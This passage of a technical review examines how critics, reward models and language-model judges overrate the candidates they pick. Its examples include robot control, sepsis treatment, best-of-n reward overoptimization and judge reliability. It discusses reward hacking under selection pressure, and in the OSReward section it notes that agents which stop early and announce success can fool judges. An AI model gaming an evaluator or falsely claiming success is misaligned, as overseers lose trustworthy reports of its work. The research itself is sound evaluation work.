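Park compared having the robot take the highest-scoring sequence with having it first discard every sequence whose score was more than half the interquartile range above the upper quartile. Park also tested a second policy (GR00T N1.5), a pool with eight proposals from each policy, and an earlier critic called DEAS, which learns from its own estimates of later steps. The table gives the percentage of 360 kitchen scenes in which the robot succeeded.

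| Critic | Sequence carried out | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | Both policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single proposal | 49.7 | 71.1 | – |
| DEAS, original network | Highest score | 23.1 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| DEAS, original network | Highest after discarding | 36.9 | 72.2 | 50.8 |
| DEAS, Park's network | Highest score | 49.2 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| DEAS, Park's network | Highest after discarding | 50.8 | 73.6 | 68.1 |
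| Park's critic | Highest score | 51.9 | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| Park's critic | Highest after discarding | 59.2 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

With the original DEAS network, choosing the proposal with the highest score cut π0.5's success rate by more than half. With Park's critic, this method didn't lower the success rate, but it was hardly better than using a single proposal. Discarding the top-scoring proposals helped in every comparison. With 360 scenes, differences of up to about seven points could be due to chance, and Park trained each critic only once, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than most of the individual gaps.

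Park attributes the gain to removing overestimated outliers, but the discarded scores may have been ordinary. The rule would discard the top score in about four out of five decisions even if the 16 scores were normally distributed, and it did so in 81% of a sample of about 3,900 decisions. The results do suggest that sequences at the very top of the ranking were worse than those just below it. Extra candidates can do harm when this happens, and Park saw some sign of that. With both policies in the pool, success fell from 75.8% with 16 candidates to 67.2% with 64, even with the discard rule applied.

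The choice of recordings also mattered. When Park trained the critic only on attempts by GR00T N1.5, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 49.7% to 44.7%. The drop could be due to chance, but the DEAS critic lost eight points in the same test. This evidence of overestimation is all indirect, because Park measured how often the robot succeeded and did not compare the critics' scores with the returns that followed.

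Testing is even harder in medicine. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate how clinicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model proposes eight of 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs. A critic trained with an upper expectile ranks the eight. The critic gives each treatment two scores, and the system sets aside treatments whose scores differ widely, unless that would leave none.

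The system's estimated value for 500 test patients was 0.88 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with a discount for delay. The estimate for clinicians was 0.67, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.09 to 0.30. At a second hospital the difference was 0.06, and the interval included zero.

No patient received the system's treatments, so these values are estimated from records of what clinicians did. The method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the system would have chosen. The weights were so uneven that this part of the estimate effectively depended on about two of the 500 patients. The rest of the estimate came from other networks, which were trained on the same kind of records and also have to extrapolate to rare treatments. Without the disagreement rule, the estimate was 1.02, more than any policy could achieve. Pei and colleagues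 therefore did not measure how much their critic overestimates the treatments it selects.

They measured how far selection moved away from recorded practice. For each recorded treatment, they divided its probability under the new policy by its probability under a model of the clinicians, and capped the ratio at a factor of 20 in either direction. When the critic picked freely from all 25 treatments, 91.8% of the ratios hit the cap. When it picked from eight proposals by the language model, 47% did. Part of this difference is automatic, because a policy that always takes the top treatment gives every other treatment a probability of zero. Still, at most decision points, free choice led to a treatment the clinicians had not given, so the records provide little evidence about its results.

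### What changes when the evaluator is fixed

The growth from 1.54 to 15.4 in the ten-action example depends on repeated updating, in which later scores are used to build the training targets for earlier ones. Prompted judges and reward models trained on finished attempts have no training targets built from their own scores, so their inflation is not multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and their scores do not grow out of control. An agent that uses one of these evaluators at 21 steps makes 21 separate choices with inflated scores.

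Critics that learn partly from real outcomes fall in between. The blended target that Zainullina and colleagues used for their coding critic can carry errors in the critic's own estimates back to earlier steps, but it doesn't select the highest of several scores. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 that using more of the observed rewards should reduce overestimation. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) applies the same kind of step-by-step learning to a critic that writes a short description of what is likely to happen after an action. The critic's target describes how the current policy would continue, so it also doesn't take a maximum over scores.

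The maximum is often unnecessary when training a critic. If an agent will choose one action and then continue as usual, the relevant value is the return under its usual policy, which a critic can learn from recordings of the same agent. But as AntMaze shows, the values learned without the maximum do not reflect that parts of two mediocre runs could be combined into a good one.

Even when training avoids scoring unrecorded actions, they are still a danger when the critic chooses what to do. Park's critic never used a score for an unrecorded sequence in training, yet its top choice was little better than a single proposal. A fixed judge has the same problem with commands unlike those it scores accurately.

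A fixed evaluator also lacks the correction that helped the Atari agents. When a coding agent runs an overrated command, the judge can read the error message at the next step, which may be enough to save that attempt. But the judge does not change, so it is likely to overrate the same command in the next attempt. Across attempts, the agent is in much the same position as the second Hopper agent, even though it acts in a real environment. *Best-of-Q* addresses this by letting the agent act on the critic's choices, adding the new runs to the dataset and retraining the critic, so that an overrated action eventually appears in the data with its result.

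## Reward models choosing the best of many samples

Errors in a fixed reward model can make the chosen answer worse as the number of candidates grows. Testing this requires the true value of thousands of answers to the same prompt, and paying people to rate that many is too expensive.

### A large reward model in place of human judgment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. They called it the *gold* model and treated its score as an answer's true value. They then tested how well smaller reward models, the *proxies*, could choose answers:

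1. A GPT-3 generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.
3. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. The generator wrote $n$ answers to a prompt, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

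As $n$ grew, the proxy's score for its own pick kept rising. The gold score of the pick rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the KL divergence between the picked answers and the generator's ordinary ones. They calculated it with the usual formula for best-of-n,

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-n puts weight $n u^{n-1}$ on quantile $u$ of the ranking. The formula follows because the divergence is the average logarithm of this weight over the picked answers. The divergence is 1.2 for eight candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for sixty thousand.

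The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although Gao and colleagues treated it as exact. It assumes that the generator never writes the same answer twice. A repeated answer occupies a range of quantiles, and merging that range into one answer can only lower the divergence. Suppose a generator has two equally likely commands. Best-of-eight picks the better one 99.6% of the time, and the divergence is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. The divergence can never exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however many candidates the generator draws. The formula is close for long answers, which rarely repeat, but it can be far too high for an agent that keeps proposing the same short command.

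### The curve

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score of the picked answer, measured from the generator's own average, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ give these results:

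| Number of candidates $n$ | 1 | 8 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in gold score | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

With these values, eight candidates provide four fifths of the largest possible gain. The gain declines slowly after the peak because $d$ grows only as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then predicted the results of new experiments with up to 60,000 candidates well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

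The normal model explains the first coefficient. The expected maximum $m_n$ is about 1.3 times $d$ for every $n$ from 2 to 1,000, so with normal, independent errors the gain would be almost a straight line in $d$, and $\beta$ would be close to zero. A positive $\beta$ measures a departure from that model. Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so where length no longer helps. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also make $\beta$ positive.

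They also trained the generator against the proxies with reinforcement learning. Training needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in the gold score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were more alike, and training reached the higher peak. So training against a flawed evaluator can do at least as well as selecting with it, if someone stops the training in time.

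The comparison also means KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. An agent that picks among eight commands at each of 21 steps can accumulate a divergence of 25 over a run, well above the 10 for the best of 60,000 single answers. We can't tell from the divergence alone whether the agent has passed its peak in true performance.

### What a bigger proxy and more data change

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and their $\beta$ fell smoothly with size. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

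A larger generator did not reduce the overestimate. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection improved the answers less because they were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold gain at any $n$ grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons,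 and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, though for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

On such a curve, each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which true values are normally distributed. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, even a perfect learner can only find the best of those $2M$. The expected maximum of $2M$ normal values grows as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. They also tested the curve on preference labels drawn at random, with probabilities set by the gold scores. This reversed a third of the labels, but the curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

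Both experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. If the gold model's scores don't reflect what people want, selection can do harm that neither experiment would detect. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

### A limit on the loss

Huang and colleagues proved a bound that applies to any reward model whose mean squared error $e^2$ on the generator's answers is known. It compares best-of-n with an ideal policy that gives better answers. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of that ideal policy, which is large if the generator seldom writes the answers the ideal policy gives. If true values lie between 0 and 1, and $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the average true value lost by using best-of-n is at most about

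$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n e^2},$$

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor.

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the $n$ candidates is as good as the ideal policy's answers, and it falls as $n$ grows. The second term accounts for the reward model's errors on the chosen answers. It can grow as $\sqrt{n}$ because coverage worsens with more candidates.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of candidates and the bound at that point:

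$$n = \left(\frac{2C}{e}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{loss} \approx 1.9\,(C e^2)^{1/3}.$$

For $C = 10$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is smallest at $n \approx 160$, where it is 0.19. The bound rises to 0.33 with 1,000 candidates and reaches 1, the largest possible loss, with 10,000. If $e$ is 0.1, the best $n$ falls to 34 and the bound is 0.88, which guarantees almost nothing. The pool should therefore be smaller when the reward model is less accurate, but the bound is too loose for a developer to use it to choose $n$.

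Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can lose this much. For any pool size, there is a combination of generator and reward model for which best-of-n loses on the order of $\sqrt{n e^2}$, and also one for which it loses on the order of $e^{2/3}$. The second result matches the bound at the best $n$, so no choice of $n$ can guarantee a smaller loss in general. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the smallest loss any method can guarantee, which is on the order of $\sqrt{C e^2}$, or about 0.03 in the first example.

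These are worst cases. The proof gets a loss that grows with $n$ by placing the reward model's errors on answers so rare that they appear only in large pools, and it can use a different example for each $n$. A real reward model may make most of its mistakes on mediocre answers that never come near the top, in which case accuracy need not fall.

The bound is also smaller when answers are either right or wrong. If the generator is right with probability $p$, an ideal policy that gives only the generator's right answers makes each of them $1/p$ times as likely. The first term then shrinks to about $e^{-np}$, which is close to the chance that all $n$ candidates are wrong. With $p = 1/8$ and 40 candidates, that is below 1%. A small pool is then enough, and best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

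How well best-of-n performs also depends on how we measure success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal, up to a constant factor, if we judge it by its *win rate*. A win rate is how often one answer beats another, regardless of the margin.

### Rise and fall on reasoning problems

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure true values directly. The drop in GSM8K accuracy described earlier comes from *From Curiosity to Caution*, which also tested ordinary best-of-n on two harder sets of problems. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct generated the answers, and OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, scored them.

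| Test | Highest accuracy at any $n$ | Accuracy at $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The highest accuracy is the largest of several noisy measurements, so it is slightly too high. But the 95% intervals extend at most about one point either way, which is too little to explain the drops.

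On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was right only a tenth as often as at the best $n$. The researchers attribute this to the problems being much harder than the reward model's training problems, which led it to give high scores to answers that merely looked careful. The required answer format may also have contributed. Peak accuracies of 11.5% and 17.3% are low even for a small generator, so the tests may have marked some correct answers wrong because they lacked the required final line. If the reward model gave higher scores to long answers without that line, part of the measured decline would come from answers not following the format.

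OASST wasn't an unusually poor choice for its size, though it is small and old. Two newer Skywork reward models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, did worse than OASST on GSM8K, and their accuracy also declined in large pools.

Larger reward models did much better in tests by Huang and colleagues, who drew 8,192 candidates per question from another small generator, Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the generator alone, with the reported margins of error.

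| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 16.2 ± 6.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

When the OASST reward model chose from 8,192 answers to a GSM8K question, the result was worse than taking a single answer. The three larger reward models still did much better than the generator alone on that test. A larger reward model wasn't always better, since the one with three billion parameters beat the one with seven billion on MATH. The table doesn't show whether choosing from fewer answers would have worked even better.

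### Newer reward models

Yano and colleagues chose reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a recent benchmark. They simulated best-of-n by drawing from 10,000 answers to each problem, which came from older models such as Pythia 12B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the accuracy for four of the six reward models, first on all problems and then on those where the researchers found reward hacking, meaning that accuracy eventually fell as the pool grew.

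| Reward model | All, $n=32$ | All, $n=8{,}192$ | Declining, $n=32$ | Declining, $n=8{,}192$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Across all problems combined, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates with each of the four models. Accuracy declined more often with a fifth model, RAMO.

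The steep falls in the last two columns come partly from how the researchers grouped the problems. A draw of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will usually include the pool's top-scoring answer, so accuracy at that size depends heavily on whether that one answer is right. Problems where it is wrong tend to fall in the declining group. The columns therefore show that accuracy declines on some problems, but the declines are much larger than a user would see on a typical problem.

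In about 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but the wrong answers' scores were more spread out. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy in these cases eventually falls as more candidates are drawn. Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, so either the fall must often begin only with more candidates than a developer would draw, or the tails of the score distributions must differ from those of a normal distribution.

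All these experiments used generators and reward models far weaker than today's best. They support a general expectation that better evaluators allow larger pools, but we can't infer from them where the peak is for a current system, so a developer has to measure it.

### Choosing the number of candidates

The reward model's own scores won't reveal the peak, because the score of the winning answer keeps rising after its true value has begun to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, therefore use a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true score. They call their method *HedgeTune*. It uses these scores to estimate $g(u)$, the average true value at quantile $u$ of the ranking, and looks for the $n$ at which the derivative of the pick's average true value is zero:

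$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

This finds the best $n$ if the curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but that is too broad. Suppose the answers are right in the bottom half of the ranking, wrong from there to the 99th percentile, right up to the 99.99th, and wrong above it. Accuracy is then

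$$0.5^n + 0.9999^n - 0.99^n,$$

which is 51% for one candidate, 7% for six, 94% for 500 and 37% for 10,000. The curve falls, rises and falls again. A single peak is guaranteed if $g$ itself rises and then falls, which may be common, but it is safer to plot the whole curve than to trust the first solution.

The true scores can come from known answers, people, or an evaluator too expensive to use every time. Collecting enough of them is hard when $n$ is large. At $n = 500$, 63% of the weight $n u^{n-1}$ is on the top 0.2% of answers, and a labelled sample of 1,000 contains about two such answers. Pooling samples from several prompts provides more of them, but the developer then gets one $n$ for all the prompts, even if the best $n$ varies a lot between them.

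Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They made the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this affected the top 5% of answers, tuning a variant called *soft best-of-n* raised the average true reward by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n, for pools of about 50 answers or more. Soft best-of-n picks answers at random but favours high scores, and Khalaf and colleagues tuned how strongly it favours them, not $n$.

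They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When the gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ increased, they found the peak by tuning $n$. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy's scores.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to choose $n$ for each problem without true scores. Their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the reward model's scores as it samples candidates. They assume that the distribution with the higher mean represents right answers. If the lower distribution has the wider spread, the method estimates the turning point $n^*$ from the two distributions and stops sampling once it has at least $n^*$ candidates. It never stops before 32 candidates, so it would not affect an agent that draws eight.

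With a budget of 8,192 candidates and the four reward models in the table, this rule saved 21% to 32% of the samples. It raised accuracy on the declining problems by two to six points. Over all problems, accuracy changed by less than a point, so the main benefit was needing fewer samples. The method assumes that correct answers have the higher average score, but wrong answers scored higher on average in about 11% of cases. Most of these failures were harmless, because the method stops early only if the lower-scoring group also has the wider spread.

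## Language models as judges of candidates

Many developers prompt a language model to judge the candidates instead of training a reward model. They usually check the judge by comparing its scores with reference labels, such as human ratings, and reporting one correlation over all items. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good choices, because an agent only compares candidates for the same decision.

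### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the usual overall correlation from two other measures. To get the *within-decision correlation*, subtract from each score the average score of all candidates for the same prompt, do the same with the labels, and correlate what is left. *Recovery* is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

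$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{value of the judge's choice} - \text{value of a random choice}}{\text{value of the best choice} - \text{value of a random choice}},$$

with all values averaged over prompts. The numerator is the selection gain.

In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers to a prompt have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of zero. A judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, even if it ranks the other three correctly.

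The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg notes that they are only a proxy for true quality.

The overall correlation between scores and labels was 0.47, which many developers would accept. The within-decision correlation was 0.27 and recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%.

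The difference arises because most of the variation is between prompts. On some prompts all four answers are good, and on others all four are poor. Such differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the within-decision correlation:

$$0.47 \approx \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} \times 0.53 \;+\; \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27.$$

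The 0.53 follows from the other figures. The second term is only 0.06, so a judge that cannot rank answers to the same prompt could still reach an overall correlation of 0.41.

Easy comparisons can make a judge look even better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart. Rescaling the scores to match the labels also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average across five judges, but left recovery almost unchanged because it keeps the candidates in the same order.

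In the normal model, recovery equals the within-decision correlation, $t/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, for any number of candidates, because the judge's gain and the best possible gain are both proportional to $m_n$. This agrees fairly well with Landesberg's results for five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-decision correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
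| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini swap positions when we rank the judges by within-decision correlation instead of overall correlation. The judges also differ widely, so GPT-5's 21% is not typical of all of them.

We can also estimate how much of a high score is error. An answer whose label was 10 points above its prompt's average had a score only 1.8 points above average. Combined with the correlation of 0.27, this implies that an answer *scoring* 10 points above its prompt's average had a label only about 4 points above average, so about 6 points of its lead were error.

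An agent's candidates usually come from a single generator, which may make them harder to rank. Landesberg tested this setting with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 provided the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-decision correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts.

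### When candidates share the top score

GPT-5 could score each answer with any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. When two answers to the same prompt were compared, GPT-5 gave them equal scores in 67% of pairs, while only 16% of pairs had equal labels. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time, and the choice between them was random.

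When many candidates tie for the top score, the benefit of a larger pool is limited. In the earlier example, where commands succeeded 50% of the time on average, choosing the top-scoring command raised this to 60% with eight candidates and 73% with a thousand. Suppose instead that the judge gives 9 out of 10 to every command that seems better than average. About half the pool gets a 9, and a random choice among these succeeds about 56% of the time, however large the pool is.

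The coarse scale also stops extra candidates from inflating the winner's score, which stays at 9 as the pool grows. But a 9 is weak evidence of the winner's true value, because the judge also gives that score to commands it only slightly prefers to the average one.

The number of possible scores matters less than how widely the candidates spread across them. In a simulation by Landesberg with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels would be nearly as good as continuous scores if the answers to one prompt used all of them. In the real data, most of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, so similar answers to one prompt often got the same score.

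Fewer ties don't help if the ranking is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a language model convert pictures of tables into HTML and then revise each result seven times using a judge's feedback. A program compared all eight versions with the correct table. The judge gave equal scores to 49% of the pairs of differing versions on the FinTabNet dataset and 38% on OmniDocBench. Other judges tied on as few as 6% of pairs, but their rankings had almost no correlation, or a negative correlation, with the correct rankings.

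Kim measures recovery relative to the first version instead of a random choice. Converted to Landesberg's definition, the judge's recovery was about 2% on FinTabNet and 13% on OmniDocBench when ties were broken at random. On FinTabNet, it rose to 25% if ties went to the earliest version and fell to −11% if they went to the latest. Revision tended to make those tables worse, so a rule that favoured early versions did well even without using the judge's scores.

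### Comparing candidates in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to identify the better one by comparing them directly. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 could declare a tie, but did so for only 3.9% of the pairs, while its separate scores tied on 59.8%. Direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

The improvement came from 3,662 pairs in which the two answers had equal separate scores but different labels. GPT-5 chose one answer in 98% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices agreed with the labels. It could therefore often tell apart answers that had received the same score.

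However, this was a choice between two answers, which is easier than best-of-4. The set also included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and these raised the recovery figures. When Landesberg used the available comparisons to choose among four answers to 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons needed to cover every pair of answers.

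In a stricter test that used all six comparisons, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for pairwise judging and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% in the main experiment, so neither figure reliably predicts recovery on other prompts. Kim's pairwise tournaments didn't reliably beat random choice. When Kim repeated them on 40 tables, the same version won only about a fifth of the time.

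An agent that sees only the winner of a comparison also can't tell whether the difference was large enough to matter. In Yagubyan's tests, both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, and the average gap between them was 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The judges still picked winners, but often inconsistently.

### Averaging removes only part of the error

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random part of a judge's error. If this part has standard deviation $s_\varepsilon$ and the systematic part has standard deviation $s_b$ among the candidates, the within-decision correlation after $k$ repeats is

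$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + s_b^2 + s_\varepsilon^2/k}}.$$

With $t = s_b = s_\varepsilon = 1$, this is 0.58 for one score and 0.67 for the average of five. It cannot exceed 0.71, however many scores the developer averages.

Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times on a sample of 500 prompts. Averaging the scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which could be due to chance. Scoring every answer once, then rescoring the top two only if they were close, achieved most of that gain, with 51.0% accuracy and 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

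Yagubyan estimated how many repeated pairwise verdicts a majority vote needs to match the result of fifty trials 95% of the time. The average was 11, rising to 15 for the questions where verdicts varied most. Matching the fifty-trial result shows only that the vote is stable. If the judge prefers the longer of two answers because of its length, adding votes makes that mistake more consistent.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges' preference for longer answers by adding the same harmless padding to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a much stronger one. However, Landesberg found no systematic effect of length on GPT-5's errors.

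The same work on changing judges also measured how similar repeated votes are. With Qwen3 judges, the correlation between votes from the same model was between 0.94 and 0.97. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $k$ equally correlated votes are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At $\rho = 0.95$, even a thousand votes are worth only 1.05 independent ones. MiniMax's votes had correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71, so no number of them is worth more than about 1.5.

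Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second dataset, the panel scored 6.5 points lower than its best member.

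People often disagree about these classification questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. But on a set of pairwise preference questions, which are closer to choosing between candidates, the nine votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Judges may also share stylistic preferences. In an example from Kim, the first transcription put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did. The judge called this an error because it obscured the table's hierarchy, and the generator then turned the label into a full-width heading. The judge's preference was sensible for HTML, but the standard was the reference. A second judge trained on similar web pages might well have agreed with the first.

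A judge's bias toward its own writing is a particular concern when the same model proposes and judges the actions. Kim cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that judges were more useful on average when they came from a different model family than the generator. That result is consistent with this bias but doesn't isolate it, because a model may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. If the judging model wrote all the candidates, the bias raises their scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the choice. It does more harm when the judge chooses among candidates from several models.

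### Judges that accept failed attempts

The experiments so far involved short texts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 27 models as judges of complete attempts by computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen. Each judge read the task, the agent's stated thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decided whether the attempt had succeeded. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 attempts, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

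Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. Overall, the judges accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and the ratio was still about two to one among the strongest judges. On 284 hard cases, 70% of which were failures, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, as often as a judge that rejected every attempt would have been.

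The judges relied heavily on what the agent wrote. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An agent that stops early and announces success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots don't support the claim.

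Sun and colleagues also ran judges on attempts from OSWorld, an existing benchmark with a hand-written checking program for each task. Of the eight judges' pooled errors, 88% were false positives, meaning the judge accepted an attempt the program had failed. On runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The false-positive rates appear to be shares of all runs, since they account for most of the 24% and 43% of verdicts that were wrong.

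Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to five screenshots being too few to confirm that a long task is complete. But on their own benchmark, showing the judges from one to sixteen screenshots made no consistent difference, although that test didn't look at long runs separately. Another possible reason is that long runs fail more often, as they did in the main benchmark, so an equally lenient judge would have more failures to misjudge as successes. OSWorld's checking programs are also imperfect, so some apparent false positives may be successful attempts that a program wrongly marked as failures.

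The cause matters little when choosing among attempts, because an accepted long run is less likely to be a real success either way. Repeating the judgment or combining judges wouldn't solve the problem. Rerunning the same judge changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, and a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge. For 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

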